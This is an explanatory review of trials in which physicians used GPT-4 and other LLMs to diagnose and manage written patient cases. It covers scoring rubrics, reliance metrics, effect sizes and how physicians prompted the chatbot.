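# Physicians Using Large Language Models for Diagnosis: The Trials and the Role of Explanations

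## Diagnosis, language models and the measures used to compare them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in writing. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is an LLM with a conversational interface. Since 2023, researchers have run trials in which physicians use a chatbot to help diagnose written patient cases. They hoped that physicians and chatbots together would do better than either alone, but often they have not. Much of the debate began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as physicians without it, while GPT-4 alone outscored both groups.

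A chatbot rarely gives an answer without a rationale, meaning written reasons for the answer. The physician who has to accept or reject the answer will usually read these reasons. It is still disputed whether fluent reasons help an expert make that decision or make wrong answers harder to spot.

### From findings to a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. Clinicians gather information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests or asking a specialist. They interpret it and form a working diagnosis, and if that does not explain the patient's problem, they gather more. The working diagnosis is often a list of conditions that could account for the findings, which physicians call the differential diagnosis. New information shortens the list. Once one or two candidates remain, the physician checks whether the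 leading one explains the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's risk factors. The physician can start treatment without being certain, but needs enough confidence to choose the next step well. The patient's response to treatment provides further evidence.

Corazza, Lenti and Howdle (2020), in *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine*, work through the case of a young woman with chronic diarrhoea. Irritable bowel syndrome comes to mind first because it is common in young women, but her lack of abdominal pain counts against it and against Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Her iron-deficiency anaemia and the late onset of her periods can both result from years of poor absorption of food. Together with the diarrhoea, they point to coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. The next steps are a blood test for coeliac antibodies and perhaps a biopsy of the intestine. An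 internist who has seen such patients may recognise the pattern almost at once, while a beginner works through the candidates one by one. Either way, the written result includes a differential with the findings for and against each candidate, a final diagnosis, and next steps. Participants in trials have to provide some or all of these parts.

### What a model returns for the same case

An LLM can produce the same parts from the text of a case. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) used a version of PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, that they had trained further on medical text. Their prompt, the instruction given with the case, was to list the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line. The paper's sample list begins with Sézary syndrome, a rare lymphoma that affects the skin, followed by two related cancers, eczema,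 psoriasis, a severe drug reaction and several others, and ends with lupus.

Physicians in the same study used the model through a chat window. The suggested opening message was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. Physicians' questions averaged nine words, and the model's replies averaged about 240.

McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that a model can answer the same question differently when it is run again or when the question is rephrased. A model may also make up facts. A pilot for the Google study suggested that physicians would ask about laboratory values or scans missing from the case text and that the model would invent them, so McDuff and colleagues cautioned participants against such questions.

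### Vignette trials and their two questions

Most of the trials use vignettes, which are written patient cases with history, examination and test results. With vignettes, every participant assesses the same patient, and graders can agree beforehand on what a good answer contains. Goh and colleagues based theirs on real patients and chose unpublished cases so that GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. They also replaced terms that would give away a diagnosis. For instance, they described livedo reticularis as a lacy, purple and red rash.

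By the time a participant reads a vignette, someone has already talked to the patient, decided what to examine and written down what seemed relevant. The participant therefore starts well into the diagnostic loop, and a high score is evidence of good reasoning from a tidy summary. Goh and colleagues warn against treating such a score as a reason to let a model diagnose without a physician.

The full design has three groups. The first is physicians who may use whatever they normally consult, such as the clinical reference UpToDate or a web search, but no LLM. The second is physicians who may also use the LLM. The third is the LLM alone. Researchers give it the vignettes with their own prompt, and graders score its answers without knowing which answers came from people. This design allows the comparisons that McKinney and colleagues list as common: physicians against the model, physicians with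 the model against physicians without it, and physicians with the model against the model alone.

Comparing assisted with unassisted physicians shows whether the model improves their performance, while comparing assisted physicians with the model alone shows whether adding a physician improves on the model. These comparisons are easy to confuse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

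Across 106 experiments from many fields, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average but no synergy. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reported an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI and used AI agents for the searching and data extraction. It found the same pattern in 420 papers, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. The shortfall rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most studies in this field therefore cannot show whether the person added anything.

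The effect of pairing people with AI depends on which is better at the task alone, and the averages don't show this. In one experiment that the 2024 analysis discusses, people classifying bird photographs were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it, which would apply to physicians whenever the model alone outscores them.

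Providing explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but was associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 comparison exploratory, and they cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effects of other features of the experiments that included them.

Which question matters depends on the decision at hand. If the law or patient safety requires a physician to make the final decision, a hospital mainly needs to know about augmentation. The claim that a physician serves as a check on the model also requires evidence that the physician's departures from the model's answers do more good than harm.

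### How graders score the answers

Final-diagnosis accuracy is the share of cases in which a participant's single final diagnosis is correct. Graders have to decide how exact that diagnosis must be. Goh and colleagues gave two points for the most correct diagnosis and one point for a diagnosis that was plausible, or correct but too general. They also ran the analysis counting any score above zero as correct.

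Top-10 accuracy is more lenient, since a list counts as correct if the true diagnosis appears anywhere among its first ten entries. If the patient behind the sample list above had turned out to have psoriasis, which was fifth, the list would have counted as correct under top-10 accuracy but not under top-1. The two scores can differ widely. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, the model's lists included the right diagnosis in 59% of cases and ranked it first in 29%.

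The diagnostic reasoning score covers a physician's reasoning as well as the final answer. Goh and colleagues adapted it from structured reflection, a technique in which physicians set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The participant fills in a grid with three candidate diagnoses, the findings that favour or oppose each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders give each plausible candidate up to one point. They mark the supporting findings, the opposing findings, the final diagnosis and the next steps from zero to two each, then convert the total to a percentage.

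In the coeliac case, a physician who wrongly settled on irritable bowel syndrome would lose at most two points for the final diagnosis and could still score well on everything else. A physician who leaves a box empty gets no points for it. Someone who has the right disease in mind but writes little can therefore score below someone who writes everything down. This matters when physicians are compared with a language model, which is built to produce text.

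### Automation bias, anchoring and unfaithful reasons

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it by following an AI's wrong advice.

Anchoring means that later judgements are drawn towards the first opinion seen, and it can happen without AI. In Corazza and colleagues' example, a gynaecologist has already attributed the young woman's anaemia to abnormal bleeding from the womb. A physician who treats that as settled stops looking for a cause in the gut. The anchor can also be one's own first guess. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out this risk in studies that ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The term also applies to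 language models, whose answers can be drawn towards an opinion in the prompt.

A rationale is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Suppose a physician enters the coeliac case and adds that a colleague suspects coeliac disease. The model answers coeliac disease, and its rationale cites the anaemia and the late first period. The rationale is plausible because those reasons are medically sound. But if the model would have answered irritable bowel syndrome without the colleague's remark, the rationale is unfaithful because it omits the remark that changed the answer. A rationale that gave the colleague's suspicion as the only reason would be faithful but would convince few readers.

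The physician sees only the text and can judge whether the reasons are plausible, but can hardly tell whether they are faithful. McKinney and colleagues cite several studies in which the stated reasoning diverged from the process that produced the output. They also use "faithfulness" for a different property, whether a source document supports a generated text such as a discharge summary.

### When a physician adds to the model

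To find out whether physicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice, a study has to record their answers before they see it. Schemmer and colleagues propose a sequence in which the person answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Cases where the first answer and the advice agree are excluded, because nobody can tell which one the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the remaining outcomes. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching to the AI's answer is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance.

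Two ratios summarise a person's record:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the physician was first wrong and the model right, the share in which the physician switched to the model's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the physician was first right and the model wrong, the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

Someone with perfect discrimination would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both at about 64% in physicians. They note that automation bias would appear as a high RAIR with an RSR near zero.

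The ratios can show effects that a single accuracy figure hides. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with the help of a text classifier. When the words that most influenced the classifier were highlighted, RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, while RSR stayed at about 70%. In this task, explanations made people more willing to take good advice without clearly making them more likely to accept bad advice.

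The same ratios give the condition under which a physician adds to a model. Let *s* be the share of cases that both get right on their own, *a* the share that only the physician gets right, and *b* the share that only the model gets right. The model alone is right on *s* + *b*. Assume that shared answers stay unchanged, so that where both were right the physician stays right and where both were wrong the physician stays wrong. The assisted physician then keeps a fraction RSR of *a* and picks up a fraction RAIR of *b*, and is right on

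*s* + *a* × RSR + *b* × RAIR.

Subtracting *s* + *b* shows that the assisted physician beats the model alone only when

*a* × RSR > *b* × (1 − RAIR).

The left side represents the model's errors that the physician corrects, and the right side represents the model's correct answers that the physician rejects. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise find that, in yes-or-no decisions, a person improves on an AI only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. For the physician to do better with the model than without it, *b* × RAIR must exceed *a* × (1 − RSR), a condition that is easy to meet when the model is much stronger than the physician.

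The answers to the two questions can differ. In an invented example with 100 vignettes, the physician's RSR is 80% and RAIR is 50%.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Physician right after seeing the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 8 |
| Only the model | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

The physician alone diagnosed 70 cases correctly, and the model alone 80. With the model's help, the physician got 78 right, which is 8 more than without it but 2 fewer than the model alone. The assisted physician was right in 8 cases that the model got wrong, but wrong in 10 that the model got right. With RSR at 80%, RAIR would have to exceed 60% for the assisted physician to outperform the model.

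A more accurate model is harder for a physician using it to beat. Suppose the model alone is right on 90 cases and the physician alone is still right on 70, with 4 that only the physician gets right and 24 that only the model does. To beat the model, a physician who never gave up a right answer would need a RAIR above 83%. Deferring to the model on every case would only match its score. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in yes-or-no decisions, when an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who overrides a fifth or more of its answers cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to override.

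Real trials fit this arithmetic imperfectly. When the physician's first diagnosis and the model's are both wrong, the physician sometimes arrives at a third that is right. The condition also assumes that the physician sees the same answer that graders scored for the model alone, but physicians who write their own prompts may well see a different one. It also requires a record of the physician's answer before seeing the model's. Goh and colleagues gave their assisted physicians the chatbot from the start, so their trial yields a score for each group but neither RAIR nor RSR.

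## The 2024 trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis and its companion on treatment decisions

Goh and colleagues ran their diagnosis trial between 29 November and 29 December 2023. They recruited 50 physicians through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six had finished their training (attending physicians) and 24 were still training in a specialty (residents). All but six worked in internal medicine, and their median time in practice was three years.

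The researchers gave 25 of the 50 physicians, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, running GPT-4. They could also consult any conventional resources they liked. The other 25, the control group, had only the conventional resources. Goh and colleagues gave no instruction on how to write prompts or when to use the chatbot, because hospitals were already giving staff chatbots with little or no training. Nine of the physicians given the chatbot had used it at most once before. Three chat transcripts went missing, but the other 22 show that those physicians all used the chatbot.

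Participants had one hour to complete as many of six vignettes as they could without sacrificing quality, with a coordinator present online or in a computer room. The vignettes came from a set of 105 that researchers had used in 1994 to test four earlier diagnostic programs. Four members of the research team each read at least 50 of them, then agreed on a shortlist that avoided exceedingly rare diseases and simple cases with few plausible diagnoses. They stopped at six because nobody in the pilot had finished more in an hour. The median participant completed five, and the graders received 244 completed cases in total. A later trial on whether the physician or the model should give the first opinion reused the vignettes.

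### How an answer earns points

The investigators published one of the six cases. *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, summarises it. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after a balloon angioplasty to widen a coronary artery, and he had received the blood thinner heparin for 48 hours after the procedure. He feels feverish and tired, and blood tests show new anaemia and a build-up of waste products that healthy kidneys clear. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off an artery wall and block smaller vessels downstream.

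On the structured-reflection grid, physicians could earn up to three points for their three candidate diagnoses combined, twelve for the findings for and against them, and two for the final diagnosis. Findings against a candidate could include those the physician would have expected but did not see.

Descriptions of how the rubric scores next steps differ. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which used the rubric again with a newer model, describes two points for each of up to three steps, which would bring the maximum to 23. The published scores better fit a maximum of 19, with two points for all the next steps together. The trial's preprint, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gives the control group's median as 73.7%, which is 14 points out of 19.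 The other medians and quartiles also fit a maximum of 19 if graders could award half points.

An invented answer to the cholesterol case shows what 14 points might look like.

| Part of the answer | What the physician wrote | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Cholesterol embolism; internal bleeding caused by heparin; narrowed leg arteries | 3 | 3 |
| Findings in favour | Complete for the first two, partial for the third | 5 | 6 |
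| Findings against | Complete for bleeding, partial for narrowed arteries, blank for cholesterol embolism | 3 | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | Cholesterol embolism | 2 | 2 |
| Next steps | A kidney scan, but no biopsy | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 14 | 19 |

This physician got the diagnosis right and scored 74%. A colleague who wrongly settled on internal bleeding but completed everything else fully would score 17 out of 19, or 89%, even with no points for the final diagnosis. Goh and colleagues intended this, and did not deduct points for sound reasoning about a candidate that turned out to be wrong. But a 90% score therefore does not mean being right nine times out of ten, as a newspaper reader might assume.

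Two physicians graded each case and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was 0.66 on kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Goh and colleagues describe this as within the usual range for studies of diagnosis.

### What the chatbot added

The median score was 76% for physicians with the chatbot and 74% for the control group, a gap of half a point on the 19-point grid. Scores varied far more within each group. The middle half ran from 66% to 87% with the chatbot and from 63% to 84% without it. After allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated the benefit at 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −4 to 8 points.

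Before the trial, the researchers calculated that 50 physicians would give them a more than 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. The result therefore makes a benefit much above 8 points unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 4 or 5 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes the same point and warns against reading the trial as evidence that the chatbot makes no difference.

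The results for the final diagnosis alone are also inconclusive. Physicians using GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better-graded diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. Counting partly correct diagnoses as correct raised the odds ratio to 1.9, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. Both intervals include 1, so the results are compatible with no effect.

Assisted physicians took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the control group. After adjustment, they were 82 seconds faster than the control group, but the confidence interval ranged from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

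Residents scored an estimated 3 points higher with the chatbot, and attending physicians half a point higher. Physicians who had used LLMs less than once a month scored half a point lower with it, while more frequent users scored 5 points higher and finished 140 seconds sooner. This pattern is consistent with practice helping, but there were only nine frequent users in the assisted group and twelve in the control group, and the interval for their gain in score runs from −7 to 16 points.

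### What stands behind the 92%

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers wrote a prompt, pasted it in with each of the six vignettes and its questions, and ran the full set three times in separate sessions, so the median summarises 18 answers. These carry less information than 18 answers from different physicians would, because if the model gets cholesterol embolism right on the first run, it will probably get it right on the second and third. Goh and colleagues allowed for this by treating GPT-4 as a single participant that had taken the test three times.

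On that basis GPT-4 outscored the control group by 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30, which is equivalent to a lead of between less than half a point and almost six points on the grid. Goh and colleagues write in their discussion that GPT-4 did significantly better than both groups of physicians, but they report the difference only for the control group. For the physicians who used GPT-4, they give only the medians, which were 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for the assisted physicians.

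Brodeur and colleagues gave the same six vignettes to o1-preview, a newer model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and took one answer per case. Its median score was 97%. They estimated that it scored 20.2 points higher than the control group (interval −0.4 to 40.9) and 18.6 points higher than the physicians who had used GPT-4 (−2.0 to 39.3), but both intervals included zero. They nevertheless conclude that o1-preview showed superhuman performance in every one of their experiments. Their own analysis of these six cases does not establish that. The lead may well be real, but a larger set of cases would be needed to confirm it.

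The difference in prompts also complicates the comparison. The researchers revised theirs repeatedly, following published advice on how to instruct an LLM, and it gave GPT-4 the whole case and every question at once. The physicians had to write their own prompts under a time limit. The "model alone" result therefore depended on the researchers' prompt as well as on GPT-4, and some unknown part of the 16 points is due to that prompt. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group of physicians who received GPT-4's answers to the researchers' prompt.

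The rubric may also account for some of GPT-4's lead. The model's median corresponds to 17.5 points and the control group's to 14. The total score does not show whether the 3.5-point difference came from more correct diagnoses or from fuller lists of findings.

### The authors' explanations and their warning

Goh and colleagues had not expected GPT-4 alone to do better than physicians who could consult it. Their main explanation is that an LLM's answers depend heavily on how the user words the request. If so, training physicians to write better prompts might help, or hospitals could build a tested prompt into their record systems. They also suggest changing how the chatbot responds, for instance by having it point out findings that do not fit the physician's diagnosis.

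According to The Star, two of the investigators, Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen, read the chat logs and saw physicians dismissing suggestions they disagreed with and using the chatbot like a search engine.

The trial could not test any of this, as *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes, because everyone in the assisted group had the same chatbot and no training. The results for frequent users come closest to a test of the prompting explanation, but there were too few of these users to settle it. The trial also does not show what GPT-4's written reasons contributed, because the researchers did not compare answers with and without them.

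The score of the model alone drew most of the attention. Sumant Ranji, a physician who wrote an invited commentary on the trial, recalled that more than one person in an audience responded by asking "Are we going to be out of a job?" (quoted in UCSF CoDEx's *New Commentary*). Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the model could replace physicians, since clinicians had already prepared the vignettes. In the cholesterol case, for example, the text states that the pain began a few days after an angioplasty. On a ward, somebody has to ask when the pain started, find the record of the procedure and think to connect the two. The trial tested none of that work, and a higher score on the grid can't show that patients would do better.

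### The companion trial on treatment decisions

Much the same team ran a second trial, which started a day after the first began and lasted until April 2024. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial, which studied management reasoning, or decisions about what to do for a patient, such as which tests to order, whether to treat and how to follow up. In a Stanford news article, *Study suggests physician's medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025), Goh compares diagnosis to finding the destination on a map and management to choosing the route.

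Treatment decisions often have no single best answer. Suppose a hospital patient's scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a lung, where a nodule of that size has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back. If the hospital reliably arranges follow-up, the biopsy can wait for an outpatient appointment. Someone who dislikes invasive procedures might have a PET scan first, and someone with a short life expectancy might need only repeat scans.

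The researchers recruited 92 physicians through the same three institutions and gave half of them GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. This time participants received basic instruction in using the system and had technical support throughout. They had an hour for five cases, which the team adapted from a podcast series about decisions without clear right answers. Participants saw each case in stages and could not change an answer after seeing what happened next.

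A panel of five physicians wrote a scoring rubric for each case, revising it over several rounds. Any answer the panel considered reasonable earned points, up to a limit for each question, and wrong answers lost no points. One published case concerns a 72-year-old who develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder removal. It is worth up to 23 points, covering the initial tests, the decision on blood thinners and the plan for monitoring after discharge. The sample answers published with it scored 21 and 8. Because the rubrics list so many acceptable answers, a score of 40% should not be read as a pass or a fail.

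The comparison below gives median scores for the diagnosis trial and mean scores for the management trial. The differences are the researchers' adjusted estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
| Cases completed by physicians | 244 | 375 |
| Control group | 74% | 35.7% |
| Assisted physicians | 76% | 43.0% |
| Model alone | 92% | 43.7% |
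| Gain from assistance, in points | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Lead of model alone over control group, in points | 16 (2 to 30) | 7.3 (−0.7 to 15.4) |
| Change in time per case with assistance, in seconds | −82 (−195 to 31) | +119 (17 to 221) |

GPT-4 clearly improved the physicians' scores on management decisions, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. Assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone scored almost the same. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, this is augmentation without evidence of synergy. It doesn't show that the physicians contributed nothing, because GPT-4 alone again supplied few answers (25, from five runs on each case), and the interval for the difference runs from 9 points in favour of GPT-4 alone to about 7 points in favour of the assisted physicians. Armitage reports that the chatbot alone outperformed the control group, but the interval for that comparison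 includes zero.

The tie is also specific to GPT-4. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the five management cases to o1-preview, its median score was 86%, and they estimated that it outscored physicians assisted by GPT-4 by 42.5 points (interval 25.2 to 59.8). Here even five cases were enough to show a difference between the model and the physicians. They did not test physicians using o1-preview, so their study cannot show how much of that gap physicians would have closed with its help.

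### Whether the gain reflects better decisions

A rubric that gives credit for every reasonable point and ignores mistakes tends to favor long answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the management trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that assisted physicians might have scored higher only because they wrote more. Their analysis for the published version found that scores rose by about 0.3 points per 100 characters, and that adjusting for length cut the assisted physicians' gain from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7.

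The interpretation of the smaller figure depends on why the answers were longer. If a physician pads an answer with text from the chatbot, the adjustment correctly removes the credit for it. But an answer also gets longer if the chatbot reminds the physician to ask about the patient's risk of falling before prescribing a blood thinner, and then the adjustment removes part of a real benefit.

Physicians who spent longer on a case scored higher in both groups, by about 0.6 points for each extra minute. After adjusting for time, Goh and colleagues (2025) still found a gain of 5.4 points with the chatbot, so the extra two minutes that chatbot users spent seem to explain only a small part of the benefit. But physicians chose how long to spend, so the adjustment cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the chatbot.

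Because the rubric did not account for mistakes, one of the researchers also rated every answer for possible harm, without knowing which group it came from. He judged harm moderately likely in 8.5% of the assisted group's answers and 11.4% of the control group's, and highly likely in 4.2% and 2.9%, respectively. Potentially severe harm was about equally common in the two groups, at 7.7% and 7.5%. These ratings show no sign that GPT-4 led physicians to make many dangerous decisions, but they come from a single reviewer in an exploratory analysis.

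### Why assistance helped in one trial and not clearly in the other

The two results may differ less than they seem. Only one interval excludes zero, but the two mostly overlap. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the trials as independent, gives a difference of 4.5 points between the two gains, with an interval from about −3 to 12. Perhaps GPT-4 helped about equally in both trials, but the diagnosis trial, with roughly half as many physicians, was too small to detect the benefit.

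Even if the difference between the trials is real, data from the management trial count against the obvious explanation, that chatbots are more useful for management than for diagnosis. Some questions in that trial were diagnostic, such as what might account for a lung nodule, and on these assisted physicians gained 12.1 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 21.0, the largest estimated gain for any type of question. GPT-4 can evidently help physicians with diagnostic questions, at least when these come up one at a time during a longer case. The researchers had expected chatbots to be more useful for diagnosis, because they thought an LLM's way of working suited a task where a familiar pattern of findings points to a disease. They were surprised that GPT-4 helped with management decisions, which depend so much on the individual patient.

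The researchers speculate that consulting the chatbot worked as a "time out" that made physicians stop and consider the patient's circumstances. They noticed that assisted physicians more often wrote with apparent empathy about patients and colleagues. Assisted physicians also took longer in the management trial but not in the diagnosis trial, which fits this idea. To test it, the researchers propose adding a group of physicians who are told to pause and reconsider without a chatbot. If that group improved as much as the assisted one, the pause would explain the improvement.

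The answer format may matter too, although neither trial tested this. On a management question, a physician can gain points by adding a good suggestion from GPT-4 to their existing answer. The diagnosis grid has room for only three candidates and one final diagnosis. A fourth candidate earns no points, and a better final diagnosis helps only if the physician replaces their own with it.

This would also fit a puzzling contrast between the trials. In the management trial, GPT-4 scored about 7 points higher than the control group, and physicians with access to it gained nearly that much. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored about 16 points higher, but physicians with access to it gained only 2. Both leads are uncertain, and the researchers' prompt may have inflated the diagnosis lead. But if physicians readily add GPT-4's suggestions to their own ideas and are reluctant to abandon a diagnosis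 they have already made, they would miss most of its advantage in the cases where they started out wrong. Neither trial recorded what each physician believed before opening the chatbot, which would be needed to check this.

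## What physicians typed into the chatbot and what they made of the answers

Goh and colleagues mainly attributed their result to physicians prompting GPT-4 poorly. Medical Brief, a news digest, discussed this under the heading "Operator error". Researchers could test part of this explanation because the two trials kept chat logs for most of the physicians who had access to GPT-4.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined what physicians typed into the chatbot. Siden and colleagues expected physicians who entered more of the vignette to get fuller answers and score higher, because the researchers' own prompt had contained all of it.

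### Four ways to enter a case

The team first interviewed 22 physicians who had each just used GPT-4 on two diagnostic cases and one management case from the trials. Most were early in their careers, and six had little or no experience with chatbots. Siden and colleagues sorted the physicians' approaches into four types, according to how much of the vignette they gave the chatbot. Copy-pasters enter all of it, while selective copy-pasters enter only the parts they think relevant, such as the laboratory results. Summarisers describe the case in their own words, and searchers type a query of at most one sentence, as they would into a web search engine.

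The cholesterol embolism case shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose the physician suspects that heparin has caused internal bleeding. The inputs below are invented.

| Type of input | What the physician enters | Information the model gets | Information the model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | "Can heparin cause internal bleeding with back pain and anaemia?" | The drug, the back pain, the anaemia and the physician's suspicion | The patient's age, the link between pain and walking, the angioplasty, the fever, the kidney results |
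| Summary | "76-year-old man, back and leg pain on walking, new anaemia, recent heparin. Differential?" | The age, the pattern of pain, the anaemia and the drug | The angioplasty, the fever, the kidney results |
| Full paste | The entire vignette with its questions | Every finding in the vignette and the order of events | The physician's suspicion, and anything the vignette's writer left out |

The chatbot would answer the search query correctly, since heparin can cause this kind of bleeding, and the physician might well take the answer as confirmation. But nothing in the query points to cholesterol embolism. The summary leaves room for other diagnoses, but the physician has left out the angioplasty, which dislodged the cholesterol, because it seemed to have little to do with bleeding. Only the full paste includes the procedure, the delay of a few days and the failing kidneys together.

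Fifteen of the 22 physicians pasted a whole vignette at least once, six pasted parts, four summarised and seven searched. Nine tried more than one approach. Those who pasted everything mostly found it the easiest method, partly because the vignette already contained the instruction to list three diagnoses. Some who entered less feared overwhelming the chatbot or sending it down "rabbit holes". One physician preferred to summarise because pasting felt like handing over all the thinking. Another, who tried both, noticed that the chatbot picked up details from the full text that were missing from the summary. Those who searched often already knew how they would answer and wanted one missing fact.

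A separate randomised trial of ChatGPT on a chest-pain vignette, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found a similar mixture of queries. Many physicians pasted in the vignette or the question, while others asked about guidelines or evidence, such as which treatments improve outcomes after a certain type of heart attack.

### Testing the prompting explanation

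Siden and colleagues had at least two physicians review the trial logs and classify the approach used in each case. They classified each case separately because the same participating physician might paste one vignette and search on the next. If a participant used several approaches on one case, the researchers counted the one used to enter the most text. This gave them 95 scored cases from 22 physicians in the diagnosis trial and 158 from 42 physicians in the management trial.

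Pasting the whole case and searching were the most common approaches. On four of the six diagnostic vignettes, one or two physicians did not use the chatbot, and on the management cases, between two and five did not. After adjusting for differences in physician skill and case difficulty, Siden and colleagues found no type of input associated with higher scores on either kind of case.

When physicians pasted the vignette into GPT-4, it had the same findings and questions that the researchers had given it. If missing information explained most of GPT-4's 16-point lead over the physicians, scores on the pasted cases should have been noticeably higher, but they were not. This counts against the simplest version of the prompting explanation, which is that physicians scored lower than GPT-4 because they left most of the case out of their prompts.

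The management trial supports the same conclusion. All four types of input appeared there too, but those physicians scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. The same types of input were therefore present in a trial with a large gap and in one with almost no gap. The comparison is loose because the physicians in the management trial had received some basic instruction and answered different kinds of questions.

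Other versions of the explanation are still possible. The wording of the researchers' own prompt, for example, may have helped GPT-4 in a way that pasting alone does not. Siden and colleagues had also planned to classify the wording of physicians' prompts, such as whether they gave the chatbot a role or a task, but could not identify this reliably in the logs. A physician who pastes a vignette and asks for three diagnoses therefore counts as a copy-paster, as does one who gives the model the same facts but also asks it to argue against the leading diagnosis.

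Siden and colleagues also did not check whether GPT-4's replies were right, which is probably the most important gap. Suppose a physician pasted the cholesterol case and wrote down internal bleeding. The physician's score would be the same whether GPT-4 had replied "cholesterol embolism" or "internal bleeding". In the first case, the physician rejected a correct answer, and a better prompt would hardly have helped. In the second, the prompt may well have been at fault.

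The physicians also chose their own approach, probably based on how well they understood the case. They may have pasted in the whole case when they were baffled and run only a quick search when they recognised the disease. Pasted cases would then tend to be the ones physicians understood least, so equal scores could hide a real benefit from pasting. The sample is also small, with only 95 diagnostic cases divided among four types of input. An experiment that assigns the type of input at random would be needed to settle the question.

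### Checking answers against one's own knowledge

How physicians used the chatbot's output might explain the gap if their input doesn't. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) study this in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, apparently using the same 22 interviews. They sum up the physicians' accounts as "physician as filter". The physicians treated the chatbot as one more source of information, and used their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of its output were relevant to the patient. They had limited trust in it, and less when it gave no references.

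Siden and colleagues report that the physicians they interviewed generally disliked GPT-4's output on management cases. They found it too broad or not suited to the particular patient and setting, and relied on their own experience instead. Yet management is where access to GPT-4 had clearly raised physicians' scores. Many of those points may have come from the kind of broad suggestion the interviewed physicians found unhelpful, although nobody has checked this.

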